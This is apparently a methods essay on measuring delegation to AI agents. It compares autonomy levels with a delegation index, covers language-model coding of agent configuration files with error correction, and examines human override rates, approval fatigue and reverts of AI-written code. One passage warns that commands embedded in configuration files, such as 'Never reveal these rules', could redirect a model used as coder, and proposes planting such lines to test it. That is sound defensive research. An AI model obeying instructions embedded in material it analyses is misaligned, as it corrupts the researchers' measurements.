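| Meaning of a difference | Order only | Order only, within each attribute | Rough comparison | A difference in counts of provisions and constraint types |
| Averages | Not meaningful | Not meaningful | Rough | Meaningful if the coding rules stay the same |
| Evidence needed | Product documents or a trial | Source code | Logs and context | Full instructions and settings |

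Autonomy levels cannot be averaged because the distances between them are unknown. If ten agents are all at level 3 one year, and five are at level 1 and five at level 5 the next, the average is 3 in both years. Relabeling the top level as 10 would keep the order the same but raise the second average to 5.5. A study should instead publish the share of agents at each level, which does not depend on the labels.

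The index can be averaged, as Epstein and O'Halloran did by year, because it is built from counts. The share of provisions that delegate is twice as large at a delegation ratio of 0.40 as at 0.20, but the agent does not necessarily have twice as much discretion. Equal steps on the index may also represent different amounts of discretion, because adding one type of constraint lowers the index by 0.057 if 80 percent of provisions delegate and by only 0.014 if 20 percent do.

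The clearest advantage of autonomy levels over the delegation index is that they require less evidence. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) assigned levels to 30 widely used agents from public information, without testing them. But they rated the most capable version of each product that a customer could readily set up, which may not be the version most customers use.

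Even these raters had trouble matching two autonomy scales. They required at least "intermediate" autonomy on one scale, meaning that the system does most tasks independently, and equated this with level 2 on Feng's scale. But in Feng's table, an agent that plans and does most of the work is at level 3.

### Two worked cases

Assigning the refund agent a level requires deciding who its user is. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which here would be the customer. But the shop is the principal, so both cases treat its manager as the user.

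Agents at the same autonomy level can have different indexes. The refund agent works alone except when the manager must approve a refund above $200 or handle a threat to sue, so it is at level 4. Its index is 0.257, as before.

A second shop uses the same software, tools and approval rules but has replaced six of the eight delegating provisions with fixed ones. A photo is required as evidence, and a receipt is the only other document the agent may request. The agent must refuse late claims, use one named courier for every collection, set any store credit at $10, and refer complaints about outside sellers to the seller. It may still choose which chargebacks to dispute, and it may try out refund offers. Its index is 2/20 × (1 − 5/14), or 0.064, a quarter of the first agent's.

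Both agents are at level 4. Safin and Balta's second scale doesn't distinguish them either, because both can make payments, which puts them at its top level.

Suppose the first shop gives both of the manager's approval duties to a second AI model, which checks refunds above $200 and the refund agent's replies to customers who threaten to sue. The manager still gets the weekly list and the Friday sample and can switch the agent off, but has no other part in its work. This change moves the refund agent from level 4 to level 5, but its index stays the same.

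Its index is still 0.257, because one type of approval has replaced another, as when a Claude Code user switches from manual to auto mode. The frequency measure doesn't change either.

Autonomy levels mostly record when a human steps in, while the index mostly records what the principal handed over. The level therefore didn't distinguish between the shops in the first case, which had handed over different decisions, and the index didn't reflect that a human had stopped taking part in the second. The two measures overlap somewhat, because Level 1 limits what the agent decides by reserving matters of preference for the user, and the index counts approval duties.

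### When to use levels, and when to report both

Levels are also easier to explain. A manager learns more from "It works alone but needs approval for large refunds" than from an index score of 0.257. Levels can also be written into rules. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts Feng's levels and requires stricter controls at higher ones. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, with the certificate renewed if the agent's tools or surroundings change. A legal cap on the discretion index would be easier to evade, because a company could lower an agent's score by adding fixed rules about trivial matters such as greetings.

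A company could also evade a cap on levels by adding an approval step that nobody takes seriously. Feng and colleagues warn about such rubber-stamping, and point out that an agent that needs one simple approval before it can earn money may be about as risky as one that needs none. *Mind The Gap* (2026) rejects levels in regulation altogether. It argues that regulators should audit developers' decisions, such as which functions an AI agent may call and how its sandbox restricts it. That is a good reason to publish permissions beside a level, but it doesn't make the level useless, since a list of functions may not show whether anyone reviews their use.

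A study can reasonably report the level alone when it surveys many products whose users' instructions are private, as long as it presents the level as a fact about the product. The index alone is enough to compare grants that share the same product and approval settings. A study should report both if it makes claims about human control or follows AI agents over several years, because people may hand over more decisions while keeping their approvals, or give up approvals while delegating the same decisions. It should keep the two measures separate, for example by giving the average index for agents at each level. It should also report shifts between levels, since the average at level 4 can fall just because the agents with the most discretion have moved to level 5.

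## Automating the coding

Zarzycki's survey found configuration files in about 6,000 projects, far more than a research team could code by hand. Political scientists had the same problem with statutes and have tried grammar rules, classifiers trained on hand-coded laws, and large language models. For AI agents, a language model with a detailed codebook looks like the best of the three, as long as researchers measure and correct for its errors.

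### Grammar rules

Vannoni, Ash and Morelli (2020), in *Measuring Discretion and Delegation in Legislative Texts*, sort the sentences of a law by their grammar. A parser, a program that labels the parts of a sentence, finds each sentence's subject, main verb and any modal verb, such as "shall" or "may". Fixed rules then assign the sentence to one of four types.

| Type | The sentence has... | Example |
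|---|---|---|
| Delegation | a strict modal ("shall", "must", "will") with an active verb, or a delegation verb ("require", "expect") without "may" or "can"; no negation | The governor shall act |
| Constraint | a negated modal, unless the verb is a delegation verb; a strict modal with a constraint verb ("prohibit", "forbid"); or a negated permission verb | The governor shall not act |
| Permission | a permission verb ("allow", "authorize"); "may" or "can" with an ordinary verb; or a negated constraint verb | The governor may act |
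| Entitlement | an entitlement verb ("retain"); a strict modal with a passive verb; or a negated delegation verb | The governor retains the power to act |

Counting the word "shall" would be simpler, but it produces more false positives. For example, it would count "shall not be expected to" as a duty, which the parser does not.

To test the rules, Vannoni and colleagues applied them to more than 150 European laws that Franchino had coded by hand. The number of delegations the rules found in each law explained 44 percent of the variation in the hand count (an R-squared of 0.44), but for constraints the rules explained only 6 percent. The rules also found about twice as many delegations as the hand coding, probably because people count repeated statements as one. In a separate check on a sample of delegations, the parser agreed with blind hand coding more than 80 percent of the time.

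Vannoni and colleagues suspect that the poor result for constraints is partly due to subjective judgments in the hand coding. Even if they are right, a constraint ratio based on these counts would still be close to useless. In their main application, to US state laws, they found that legislatures delegated more to governors when one party controlled the whole government, as theory predicts. The result was similar when they ignored constraints, so it supports only the delegation half of the measure.

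Franchino and colleagues refined the rules by distinguishing kinds of verb. "The Commission shall inform" is a constraint, because it imposes a reporting duty, while "the Commission shall apply" confers a power. In 276 major EU laws, the resulting counts of constraints correlated with hand coding at 0.64 for national authorities and 0.47 for the Commission. The method still found too many constraints, especially on member states. The hand coder had apparently counted "member states shall" as a constraint only when detailed rules followed, and grammar alone can't show how detailed a rule is.

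In *Identifying delegation and constraints in legislative texts*, Franchino, Migliorati and colleagues (2026) describe a later version that applied extraction rules to far more text, over 600,000 sentences from 9,319 EU laws. They report that the rules performed very well when checked against human annotation, and better than transformer models, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots. So grammar rules are still competitive for texts as regular as EU law.

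### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from examples which words go with each code. In *Understanding Delegation Through Machine Learning*, Anastasopoulos and Bertelli (2019) used laws that Franchino had coded by hand as their examples. They divided 158 laws into 8,417 provisions and trained a classifier that combines many small decision trees (*Supplementary Materials for Understanding delegation through machine learning*).

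Their results use the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged provisions that really delegate) with recall (the share of delegating provisions that the classifier flags). A perfect classifier scores 1. The classifiers for delegation scored 0.754 for the Commission and 0.730 for member states, higher than the four other methods tried.

Constraints were again harder. Anastasopoulos and Bertelli trained 16 classifiers for ten categories of constraint, some for the Commission and some for national authorities. Franchino and colleagues, who required an F1 above 0.5, judged that five performed well, three were middling and eight were poor. They give several reasons:

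- Provisions in different categories can have nearly the same wording, as with approvals that are required and those that are only possible.
- Provisions in one category can have very different wording, especially rulemaking requirements, which depend on the policy.
- The same words can constrain different bodies. One regulation required the Commission to consult member states in one sentence and member states to consult the Commission in another.
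- Some categories had few examples to learn from.

The classifier could do well even on a rare category. Only 22 provisions required the Commission to hold public hearings, but the classifier found all of those in its test set, and about seven in ten of the provisions it flagged did require hearings. Legislators word this requirement consistently and differently from the others.

Accuracy, the share of all provisions coded correctly, hides these failures. One of the alternative methods found none of the Commission's reporting duties but was still 99.5 percent accurate on that category, because almost no provisions contained them.

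Small error rates can also distort the variation measure, which counts a type of constraint as present if it appears even once. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of provisions as containing a constraint, it has a 63 percent chance of marking that constraint as present in a 100-provision law that doesn't contain it. The same errors would raise the frequency measure by only about 0.01.

Bussing, Lerner and Spell (2022), in *Using Deep and Active Learning Classifiers to Identify Congressional Delegation*, trained a neural network on about 2,100 hand-coded sections of bills in Congress. It reached 90 percent accuracy on test sections. Labeling every section as not delegating would be right only about 64 percent of the time, since the network classed about 36 percent of all sections as delegating.

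Bussing and colleagues count a duty to write a report or hire staff as delegation, but Anastasopoulos and Lian exclude both. A classifier that followed one codebook perfectly would make systematic errors when scored against the other, so the two projects' accuracy figures can't be compared directly.

Bussing and colleagues also chose some of the examples for people to code by picking those the network was least certain about. Early on, for instance, the network kept misclassifying sections about the Attorney General because every other department head in its examples was a "Secretary". Choosing examples this way raised accuracy faster than choosing at random, though the advantage disappeared once the network had used the whole training set.

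### Language models

A large language model can apply a written definition without thousands of training examples. In their 2024 draft, Anastasopoulos and Lian tested several models on European provisions. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 0.84, but its precision was only 0.29, so about seven in ten of the provisions it classified as delegating authority were misclassified.

The accuracy figure is also less impressive than it looks, because a coder who always answered no would be right 78 to 85 percent of the time. Only 15 to 22 percent of the provisions in the full dataset delegate. The draft reports an F1 of 0.91 for GPT-4o, but this can't be the score for delegating provisions, because a precision of 0.29 limits F1 to at most 0.45.

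Anastasopoulos and Lian preferred a version of BERT, an older and much smaller language model, that other researchers had retrained on legal texts. Its accuracy was lower, at 0.76, but its precision was 0.34. They argue that false positives matter more than missed cases in this kind of research, though about two thirds of the model's positive answers were wrong.

The abstract of the published version, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2025) in *Delegation Across Democracies*, describes a measure of delegation only, whereas the draft described measuring both delegation and discretion. The published version also adds a test on landmark American laws, and it concludes that fine-tuned legal models such as LegalBERT identify delegating provisions with high accuracy.

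None of this shows how well current models would do. GPT-4o is more than two years old, and the prompts printed in the draft describe the text as coming from congressional bills, although the experiments used European laws. The codebook may matter as much as the model. In *DelegationBench* (2026), three models had to decide whether an AI agent should act or ask first. When a written rule settled the question, their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to both kinds of case, was between 97.3 and 100 percent. They did worse when the delegation was ambiguous. Coding a text is a different task, but the result suggests that a codebook should include explicit rules for as many borderline cases as possible.

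### Where the rules for statutes fail

Vannoni and colleagues warn that their rules would not work well on nonlegal language. In a statute, "shall" and "may" nearly always express duties and permissions, but similar words in ordinary writing often describe the future or a possibility. The table applies the rules to instructions for an AI agent.

| Instruction | Result of the grammar rules | Correct code |
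|---|---|---|
| You must run the tests | Delegation | Fixed duty, which limits the agent |
| You may choose the courier | Permission | Delegation |
| Run whichever tests seem relevant | No match | Delegation |
| Do not refund gift cards | No match | Prohibition |
| You will see an error if the server is down | Delegation | Background |

The first row shows the most serious problem. Treating "the governor shall act" as delegation makes sense because a governor has only the powers the law provides, so a duty to act usually brings some authority to decide how. But an AI agent gets its power to act from its tools and permissions, so a duty to run the tests only takes away the choice of whether to run them.

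The third and fourth rows fail because people usually write to AI agents in the imperative, with no modal verb and no stated subject. Even when there is a modal, it may not be on the list. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues quote an instruction from one project's file that AI agents "should" update the file when they learn something that future tasks might need. This leaves the agent to decide what is worth recording, but the rules don't list "should" as either a strict or a permissive modal.

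Rewriting the instructions in legal language would not help. Suppose a coder rewrites the refund agent's 20 provisions, using "may" in the eight that delegate and "shall" in those that set fixed duties. The grammar rules would then count nine delegations, such as sending the manager a weekly list and looking up the order before replying. The delegation ratio would be 9/20, or 0.45, close to the hand-coded 0.40. But none of the nine would be among the eight provisions that delegate, so a researcher who compared only the totals would wrongly conclude that the method worked.

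### A procedure for configuration files

A language model can process imperatives and background description, so it is a better starting point for coding configuration files. The procedure below adds error correction to steps that researchers have used on such files. Nobody appears to have used the full procedure to measure delegation.

1. Write a codebook that defines a provision, delegation and each type of constraint, with examples of clear and borderline cases.
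2. Have two people code a few files independently, compare their answers and revise the codebook. Repeat until new files raise no new questions.
3. Have both people code a larger random sample of whole files with the final codebook. Calculate their agreement, then have a third person settle the differences.
4. Use some of these files to develop the model's prompt and hold out the rest.
5. Fix the prompt, run it once on the held-out files and count the errors.
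6. Run it on the whole collection and correct the totals.

The codebook should describe both ends of the scale as well as the middle. *Freeing the Law with LOCUS*, for example, reserves its lowest score for laws that don't act on private parties. The decision rules for the refund agent could be the core of a codebook for AI agents.

Voria and colleagues took a similar approach when they used a model to find checkable instructions in 621 versions of configuration files. They coded versions by hand until new ones stopped raising new problems, which took 15 versions. Their prompt included the criteria, examples of clear and borderline cases, and one file. For each instruction, the model had to return the original text, its decision on each criterion and a reason. With early prompts, the model accepted too many vague statements, so the researchers tightened the definition.

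They then drew 84 versions for a human check, sampling whole files because a checker who sees only the extracted instructions can't notice what the model missed. The checker accepted 2,114 of 2,196 candidates (96 percent) as genuine instructions. This is encouraging, but the checker was the first author, who had developed the coding guide and was reviewing the model's own list. Having two people code the files before seeing the model's answers would be a stricter test. Deciding whether an instruction delegates is probably also harder than deciding whether it is an instruction.

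Human agreement limits how well we can expect the model to perform. In a study by Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues, two people assigning topics to configuration files agreed on 80.3 percent of labels, and automatic classification of the same topics had an F1 of 0.79. The classifier worked well on concrete topics such as testing but less well on vaguer ones such as maintenance. Delegation is probably closer to the vaguer topics, and so harder to code automatically.

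The agreement statistic should allow for chance. Cohen's kappa does this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders agree on 90 percent of provisions, and each marks 27 percent as delegating. If they answered at random in those proportions, they would agree 61 percent of the time, so kappa is about 0.75. If each marked only 5 percent as delegating, they would agree by chance 90.5 percent of the time, and the same 90 percent agreement would give a kappa just below zero.

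Files from one project should all go into the same set, because they often repeat each other. Bussing and colleagues likewise kept all versions of a bill together. The held-out files also have to be a random sample of the collection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains that a convenient validation sample gives the wrong error rates if some kinds of item are both harder to label and more common in the real data. Provisions that the model marked as uncertain can help improve the prompt, but adding them to the held-out sample would make the model's errors look too frequent.

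### Correcting the model's errors

The correction requires two error rates from the held-out files. Sensitivity is another name for recall, the share of delegating provisions that the model flags. Specificity is the share of other provisions that it correctly leaves unflagged. The observed share of flagged provisions mixes correct flags with false ones:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

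Solving for the true share gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a formula from 1978 that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for language models:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose that 80 of 300 held-out provisions delegate, according to the human coders. The model flags 68 of the 80, for a sensitivity of 0.85, and correctly leaves 198 of the other 220 unflagged, for a specificity of 0.90. It then flags 30 percent of the provisions in the whole collection. The corrected share is:

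(0.30 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.75 = 0.267

So about 26.7 percent of the provisions delegate. Of every 100 provisions, the model would flag about 22.7 correctly and 7.3 wrongly, for the observed total of 30.

The size and direction of the error depend on how common delegation is. The table uses the same sensitivity and specificity throughout.

| True share that delegates | Share the model flags | Precision |
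|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.8% | 31% |
| 26.7% | 30.0% | 76% |
| 40% | 40.0% | 85% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 89% |

When delegation is rare, even a fairly good coder gets most of its positive answers wrong. This may partly explain GPT-4o's precision of 0.29. The same errors would make uncorrected scores understate real differences, so a rise from 5 to 50 percent would look like a rise from about 14 to 48 percent.

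The corrected figure is uncertain because the error rates come from a sample. With 300 held-out provisions, the 95 percent interval runs from about 22 to 31 percent, even if the collection is so large that the observed share is exact. Using the 300 hand-coded provisions alone, without the model, would give an interval almost as narrow, about 5 points either way.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes an alternative called PPI++, which starts from the human result and adjusts it:

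true share = human share in the sample + λ × (model's share in the collection − model's share in the sample)

The researcher chooses the weight λ that makes the estimate most precise. Here the model flags 30 percent in both the sample and the collection, so the estimate is again 26.7 percent, but the interval narrows to about 3.5 points either way. PPI++ is therefore the better choice for a single average when the held-out files are a random sample of the same collection.

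Both intervals are too narrow if provisions in the same file resemble each other, which they probably do. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handled a similar problem in data on reviews of scientific papers by repeatedly drawing whole papers at random, along with new values for sensitivity and specificity, and recalculating the corrected share each time. A researcher could do the same with whole configuration files. Three hundred provisions might come from only ten files, so a held-out sample should include many more than ten files.

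The Rogan–Gladen formula becomes unreliable when the model codes poorly. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.60, the denominator would be 0.20, and each percentage point of error in the observed share would change the corrected share by five points. The formula can also give impossible results. If the model flagged 5 percent of provisions with a specificity of 0.90, the corrected share would be −6.7 percent. Such results will be common in single files, so the correction is suitable for averages over many grants but not for one refund agent with 20 provisions.

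If sensitivity is low, an observed share of zero is weak evidence that the true share is near zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an automated check on AI agents that handle transactions. The check reported no defects in one dataset, but it was known to catch only about a fifth of defect patterns, so the true number could have been large.

The same paper warns against mixing error rates for different units. For the constraint ratio, the frequency measure needs error rates for individual constraints, while the variation measure needs error rates for whole files, such as how often the model correctly codes a file as containing any approval duty. Correcting the average delegation ratio and the average constraint ratio separately won't give the correct average index if the two ratios are correlated, as they were in the laws Epstein and O'Halloran studied. The simplest solution is to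 publish the two corrected ratios and treat the average index as approximate.

### When the coder resembles the agent

A researcher might well use Claude to code a CLAUDE.md file that a user wrote for Claude or that Claude drafted itself. The coder and the agent would then share tendencies, which could distort the score in several ways.

The coder might mistake its own default for something the text requires. If Claude always pays refunds before the item comes back, it might read "Refund customers whose goods arrive damaged" as settling the timing, when another reader would notice that the instruction doesn't say when to pay. Such errors would understate agents' discretion. There appears to be no direct test of this, but the worry is reasonable because models often fill gaps the same way each time.

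A different problem arises if the coder's error rates depend on who wrote the file. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that applying error rates estimated on one model's outputs to another's assumes that the judge behaves the same way with both. Suppose the coder flags 30 percent of provisions both in files written by people and in files written by models. Its sensitivity is 0.85 for both, but its specificity is 0.90 for the files written by people and 0.80 for those written by models. The corrected shares are then 26.7 percent and 15.4 percent, but using one set of error rates for both groups would make them equal.

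*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* had to make a similar assumption. It measured error rates on a held-out sample of comparisons that involved AI-written reviews, then applied those rates to comparisons between human reviews. The paper calls this assumption plausible but untested. A study of configuration files can avoid it by including enough files of each kind in the held-out sample to calculate separate error rates for each kind. It would need to do the same for each model family the files address.

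A further check is to use coders from two vendors and have people review the provisions on which the coders differ. When Voria and colleagues compared a Qwen model with a Ministral model, the two agreed on only 74.8 percent of annotations. They examined the disagreements and found that Ministral had accepted vague statements that Qwen correctly excluded. But agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because models from different vendors can share a bias, such as the broad reading of rules that He and colleagues found.

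Configuration files also contain commands addressed to a model. Because the coder is a model, a line such as "Always answer in French" or "Never reveal these rules" could change how it codes the file. The prompt should clearly mark the file as material to analyze, and the researcher should plant a few such lines in test files to see whether the coder follows them. A study should also use one fixed version of the coding model. If the vendor withdraws that version, the researcher should measure the new version's errors on the same held-out files and use it to recode the old collection. Otherwise, a change of coder could look like a change in how much people delegate.

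## Checking the index against human overrides and reversals

A score coded from a grant describes what the principal wrote and set up beforehand. The principal's later actions give some evidence of whether the agent used its discretion as the principal wanted. An override is a human act that stops, changes or undoes what an AI agent did or was about to do. The table lists four kinds of override, with the denominator used to calculate the rate of each.

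| Measure | What counts | Denominator | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A human turns down an action or plan that the agent submitted | Requests for approval that a human answered | The manager refuses a $300 refund |
| Interruption | A human stops the agent while it is working | Turns, the stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping | The manager halts a batch of refunds halfway |
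| Edit before acceptance | A human changes the agent's work before using it, or has the agent change it | Pieces of work that a human accepted | The manager rewrites a draft reply |
| Later reversal | A human undoes or corrects an action after it took effect | Completed actions that someone could still undo, each followed for the same period | The manager cancels store credit within 30 days |

A change of settings can alter these rates by changing the denominator. Suppose the refund agent needs the manager's approval for refunds above $200, and the manager refuses 3 of 100 requests in a month, a refusal rate of 3 percent. The shop then raises the limit to $500, so the manager sees only 20 requests a month and refuses 2. The refusal rate rises to 10 percent, although the manager refuses fewer refunds. If the shop hands all approvals to a second AI model, the human refusal rate can no longer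 be calculated. A study should therefore publish the counts as well as the rates.

### Why rare intervention is ambiguous

Weingast and Moran (1982) pointed out in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* that the US Congress would seldom hold oversight hearings, and would pay little attention to agencies' budgets and appointments, if the threat of budget cuts or a hostile investigation kept agencies in line. Many observers in the early 1980s took these same facts as evidence that regulatory agencies had escaped Congress's control. Both explanations fit the evidence, a problem called observational equivalence.

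To tell the two explanations apart, they needed evidence other than the number of interventions. They examined whether the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, chose cases that followed the preferences of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw it. They measured those preferences with ratings of senators by Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group. Between 1964 and 1976, when the subcommittee's ratings were higher, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth in Lending Act, a consumer law, and a smaller share under an older law that protected small businesses.

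After the 1976 election, nearly the whole subcommittee changed, and its average rating fell from 57 in 1977 to 26 in 1979. The Senate then criticized the FTC at hearings, and Congress halted some of the agency's investigations. In Weingast and Moran's account, the FTC had followed the old subcommittee closely and had not had time to adjust to the new one, although it looked as if Congress was finally restraining a runaway agency. Their method is worth copying, even though their statistics cover only thirteen years of one agency and a change in public opinion could have influenced both the senators and the FTC.

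For AI agents, a researcher could ask the managers of 50 shops how they would decide the same 20 hypothetical claims, then compare each manager's answers with the decisions of that shop's agent. If the agents' decisions follow their managers' preferences, a low override rate suggests control. If the agents all decide alike whatever their managers prefer, a low rate suggests that the managers aren't checking the decisions or don't mind them. The FTC's history is also a reason for caution about sudden increases in overrides, which may only mean that the shop has a new manager.

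Congress also doesn't have to find problems itself. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguish two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up ways for citizens and interest groups to monitor agencies and complain. Fire alarms use far fewer of Congress's resources. But as Epstein and O'Halloran note, a perfect alarm system would never sound, because agencies would avoid setting it off.

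For the refund agent, the manager's Friday sample is a patrol and customers' appeals are alarms. Customers have a reason to appeal when the agent wrongly refuses a refund but not when it overpays, so appeals alone would make the agent seem to make mistakes only by being too strict. A study should therefore record what prompted each override.

### Splitting the override rate

The override rate is the product of two quantities:

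override rate = share reviewed × share of reviewed items disputed

A manager who reviews everything and disputes 2 percent has the same override rate as one who reviews 10 percent and disputes 20 percent of those. The table shows both cases for 1,000 refunds, along with a third manager who opens every refund but notices only a tenth of the bad ones. In these examples, the second manager picks refunds at random and nobody disputes a good refund.

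| Manager | Reviewed | Disputed | Override rate | Bad refunds left standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews everything carefully | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 0 |
| Reviews a tenth carefully | 100 | 20 | 2% | 180 |
| Opens everything, notices one bad refund in ten | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 180 |

A record of which refunds each manager opened would identify the second manager, but the first and third would still look the same. A second person could tell those two apart by checking a random sample of the refunds that went through. A sample of 50 would contain no bad refunds for the first manager and about nine for the third.

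How a manager chooses what to review also matters. If the second manager had picked the 100 most suspicious refunds, the other 900 might include few bad ones.

The third manager's problem is a low catch rate, the share of bad decisions that a reviewer notices:

share of reviewed items disputed = error rate × catch rate

*Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) describes a related problem, masking, in which corrections hide how often the agent is wrong. In one example, the agent is right two thirds of the time and a reviewer catches 70 percent of its errors, so 90 percent of the finished work is right. A principal who sees only the finished work may credit the agent with the reviewer's corrections and give it more authority. Azevedo recommends basing authority on the agent's success before correction. The paper relies on theory and simulation, but this part of its argument rests on arithmetic alone.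 Masking is a good reason to keep the agent's original decisions as well as the corrected ones.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people approve so many actions that they stop paying close attention. In its post on building auto mode, the company reported that Claude Code users accept 93 percent of permission prompts. In August 2026, it put the figure at 97 percent. The two figures may not show a trend, because the mix of commands that produce a prompt was also changing. The share of users with rules that let some shell commands skip the prompt was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

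A high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue, since most commands are probably harmless. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. This comparison is weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks, because a plan contains many decisions. If a plan contained 16 decisions and users had a 3 percent chance of objecting to each, they would reject about 39 percent of plans without reviewing them any more attentively than single requests.

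Planted errors are better evidence, because the researcher knows the right answer. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing harmful. Testers blocked about 17 percent of these commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the likely explanation, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

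A shop could do the same by adding fake refund requests that never pay out. Suppose the manager disputes 2 percent of real refunds and stops 3 of 20 planted bad ones. The catch rate is then about 15 percent, and the agent's true error rate is about 0.02 / 0.15, or 13 percent. With only 20 planted refunds, the 95 percent interval for the catch rate is about 5 to 36 percent, so the error rate could be from 6 to 38 percent. The estimate also depends on the planted refunds being about as hard to spot as the agent's real mistakes.

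### How people supervise Claude Code

In Anthropic's February study, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 percent of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9 percent among more experienced users. Experienced users therefore appear to supervise less when judged by auto-approval alone, but more when judged by interruptions alone. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

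That is plausible, but other explanations also fit the data. The figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings at the time steered new users toward approving each action. Longer turns would also leave more time for an interruption, so interruptions per hour might not have risen.

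The reasons for stopping help distinguish overrides from other interruptions. Claude classified 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. The table lists the most common reasons.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why humans interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user choose between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or fill in technical background | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was stuck, too slow or doing too much | 17% |
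| To ask what an unclear request meant | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for a login or other access it lacked | 12% | They preferred to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To have an action approved first | 11% | Their requirements had changed | 5% |

Users who stop the agent because they have enough help haven't overruled it. Users supplied context or corrections in only about a third of interruptions. If that share also holds for experienced users, who interrupt Claude in 9 percent of turns, they supply context or corrections in about 3 percent.

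The override rate also depends on how often Claude stops to ask questions. When an agent asks which of two approaches to take, the user decides in advance and has less to undo later. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than humans interrupted it. A new model that asks more questions could therefore lower the override rate even if users grant it the same discretion. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may also ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments.

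Between August and December 2025, human interventions among Anthropic's own staff fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. An override count needs to be paired with data like this, because the higher success rate makes it less likely that staff had merely stopped checking. But Claude judged which sessions succeeded, and the success rate covers only the hardest tasks.

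For customers who build their own products on Claude, Anthropic estimated that a human was involved in 87 percent of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67 percent for complex ones. These are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Involvement also requires much less than review. But customers may review the agent's work later, outside the data Anthropic can see. Only 0.8 percent of actions appeared irreversible, so people could in principle have undone nearly all of them, but it is unknown how many they did undo.

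All these results come from one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and the Claude Code figures mostly concern programming. Anthropic points out that software work is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and compare software before release. In law or medicine, where checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it, people may be slower to stop approving each step.

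### Reversals of AI-written code

Software projects also keep unusually good records of edits and reversals. A programmer or an AI agent usually proposes a change as a pull request, which others can review before someone merges it into the project. A later pull request that undoes the change is called a revert.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company labeled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-authored, and the number of pull requests per reviewer had doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Approvals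 without comment stayed near 50 percent, while automated AI reviews rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

With so much less human review, refusals and edits could have become rarer even if the AI's work had not improved. Reverts are less affected, since users tend to notice broken software whether or not anyone reviewed it. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that reverts miss many defects and are weak evidence of how easy the code will be to maintain. Growth in total pull requests also lowers the share, even when the number of reverts rises. At the AI usage levels of April 2026, they estimate that AI adoption had raised each developer's reverts 1.4-fold and total pull requests 1.8-fold.

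These figures also don't show how often people undo AI-written changes in particular. After June 2025, AI-labeled pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely than others to be reverts, but this reflects who writes the reverts and could mean only that people undo changes by hand. To find the reversal rate for AI-written changes, a researcher would have to link each revert to the change it undid.

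Review rates elsewhere depend on how researchers count. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public projects from 224 organizations that work on AI. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically lower for those with traces of AI, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor. A few prolific contributors probably account for much of the gap. In a study by He and colleagues, AI-authored pull requests were similarly no less likely to get a human review than others by the same author in the same month.

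Maintainers often reject AI agents' pull requests for reasons unrelated to the agent's choices. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects accepted 83.8 percent of agents' pull requests and 91.0 percent of humans'. Most rejections resulted from circumstances such as another developer having already made the change. The gap varies by tool. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) reported acceptance rates of 55.0 percent for GitHub Copilot, 71.3 percent for Claude Code and 82.6 percent for humans.

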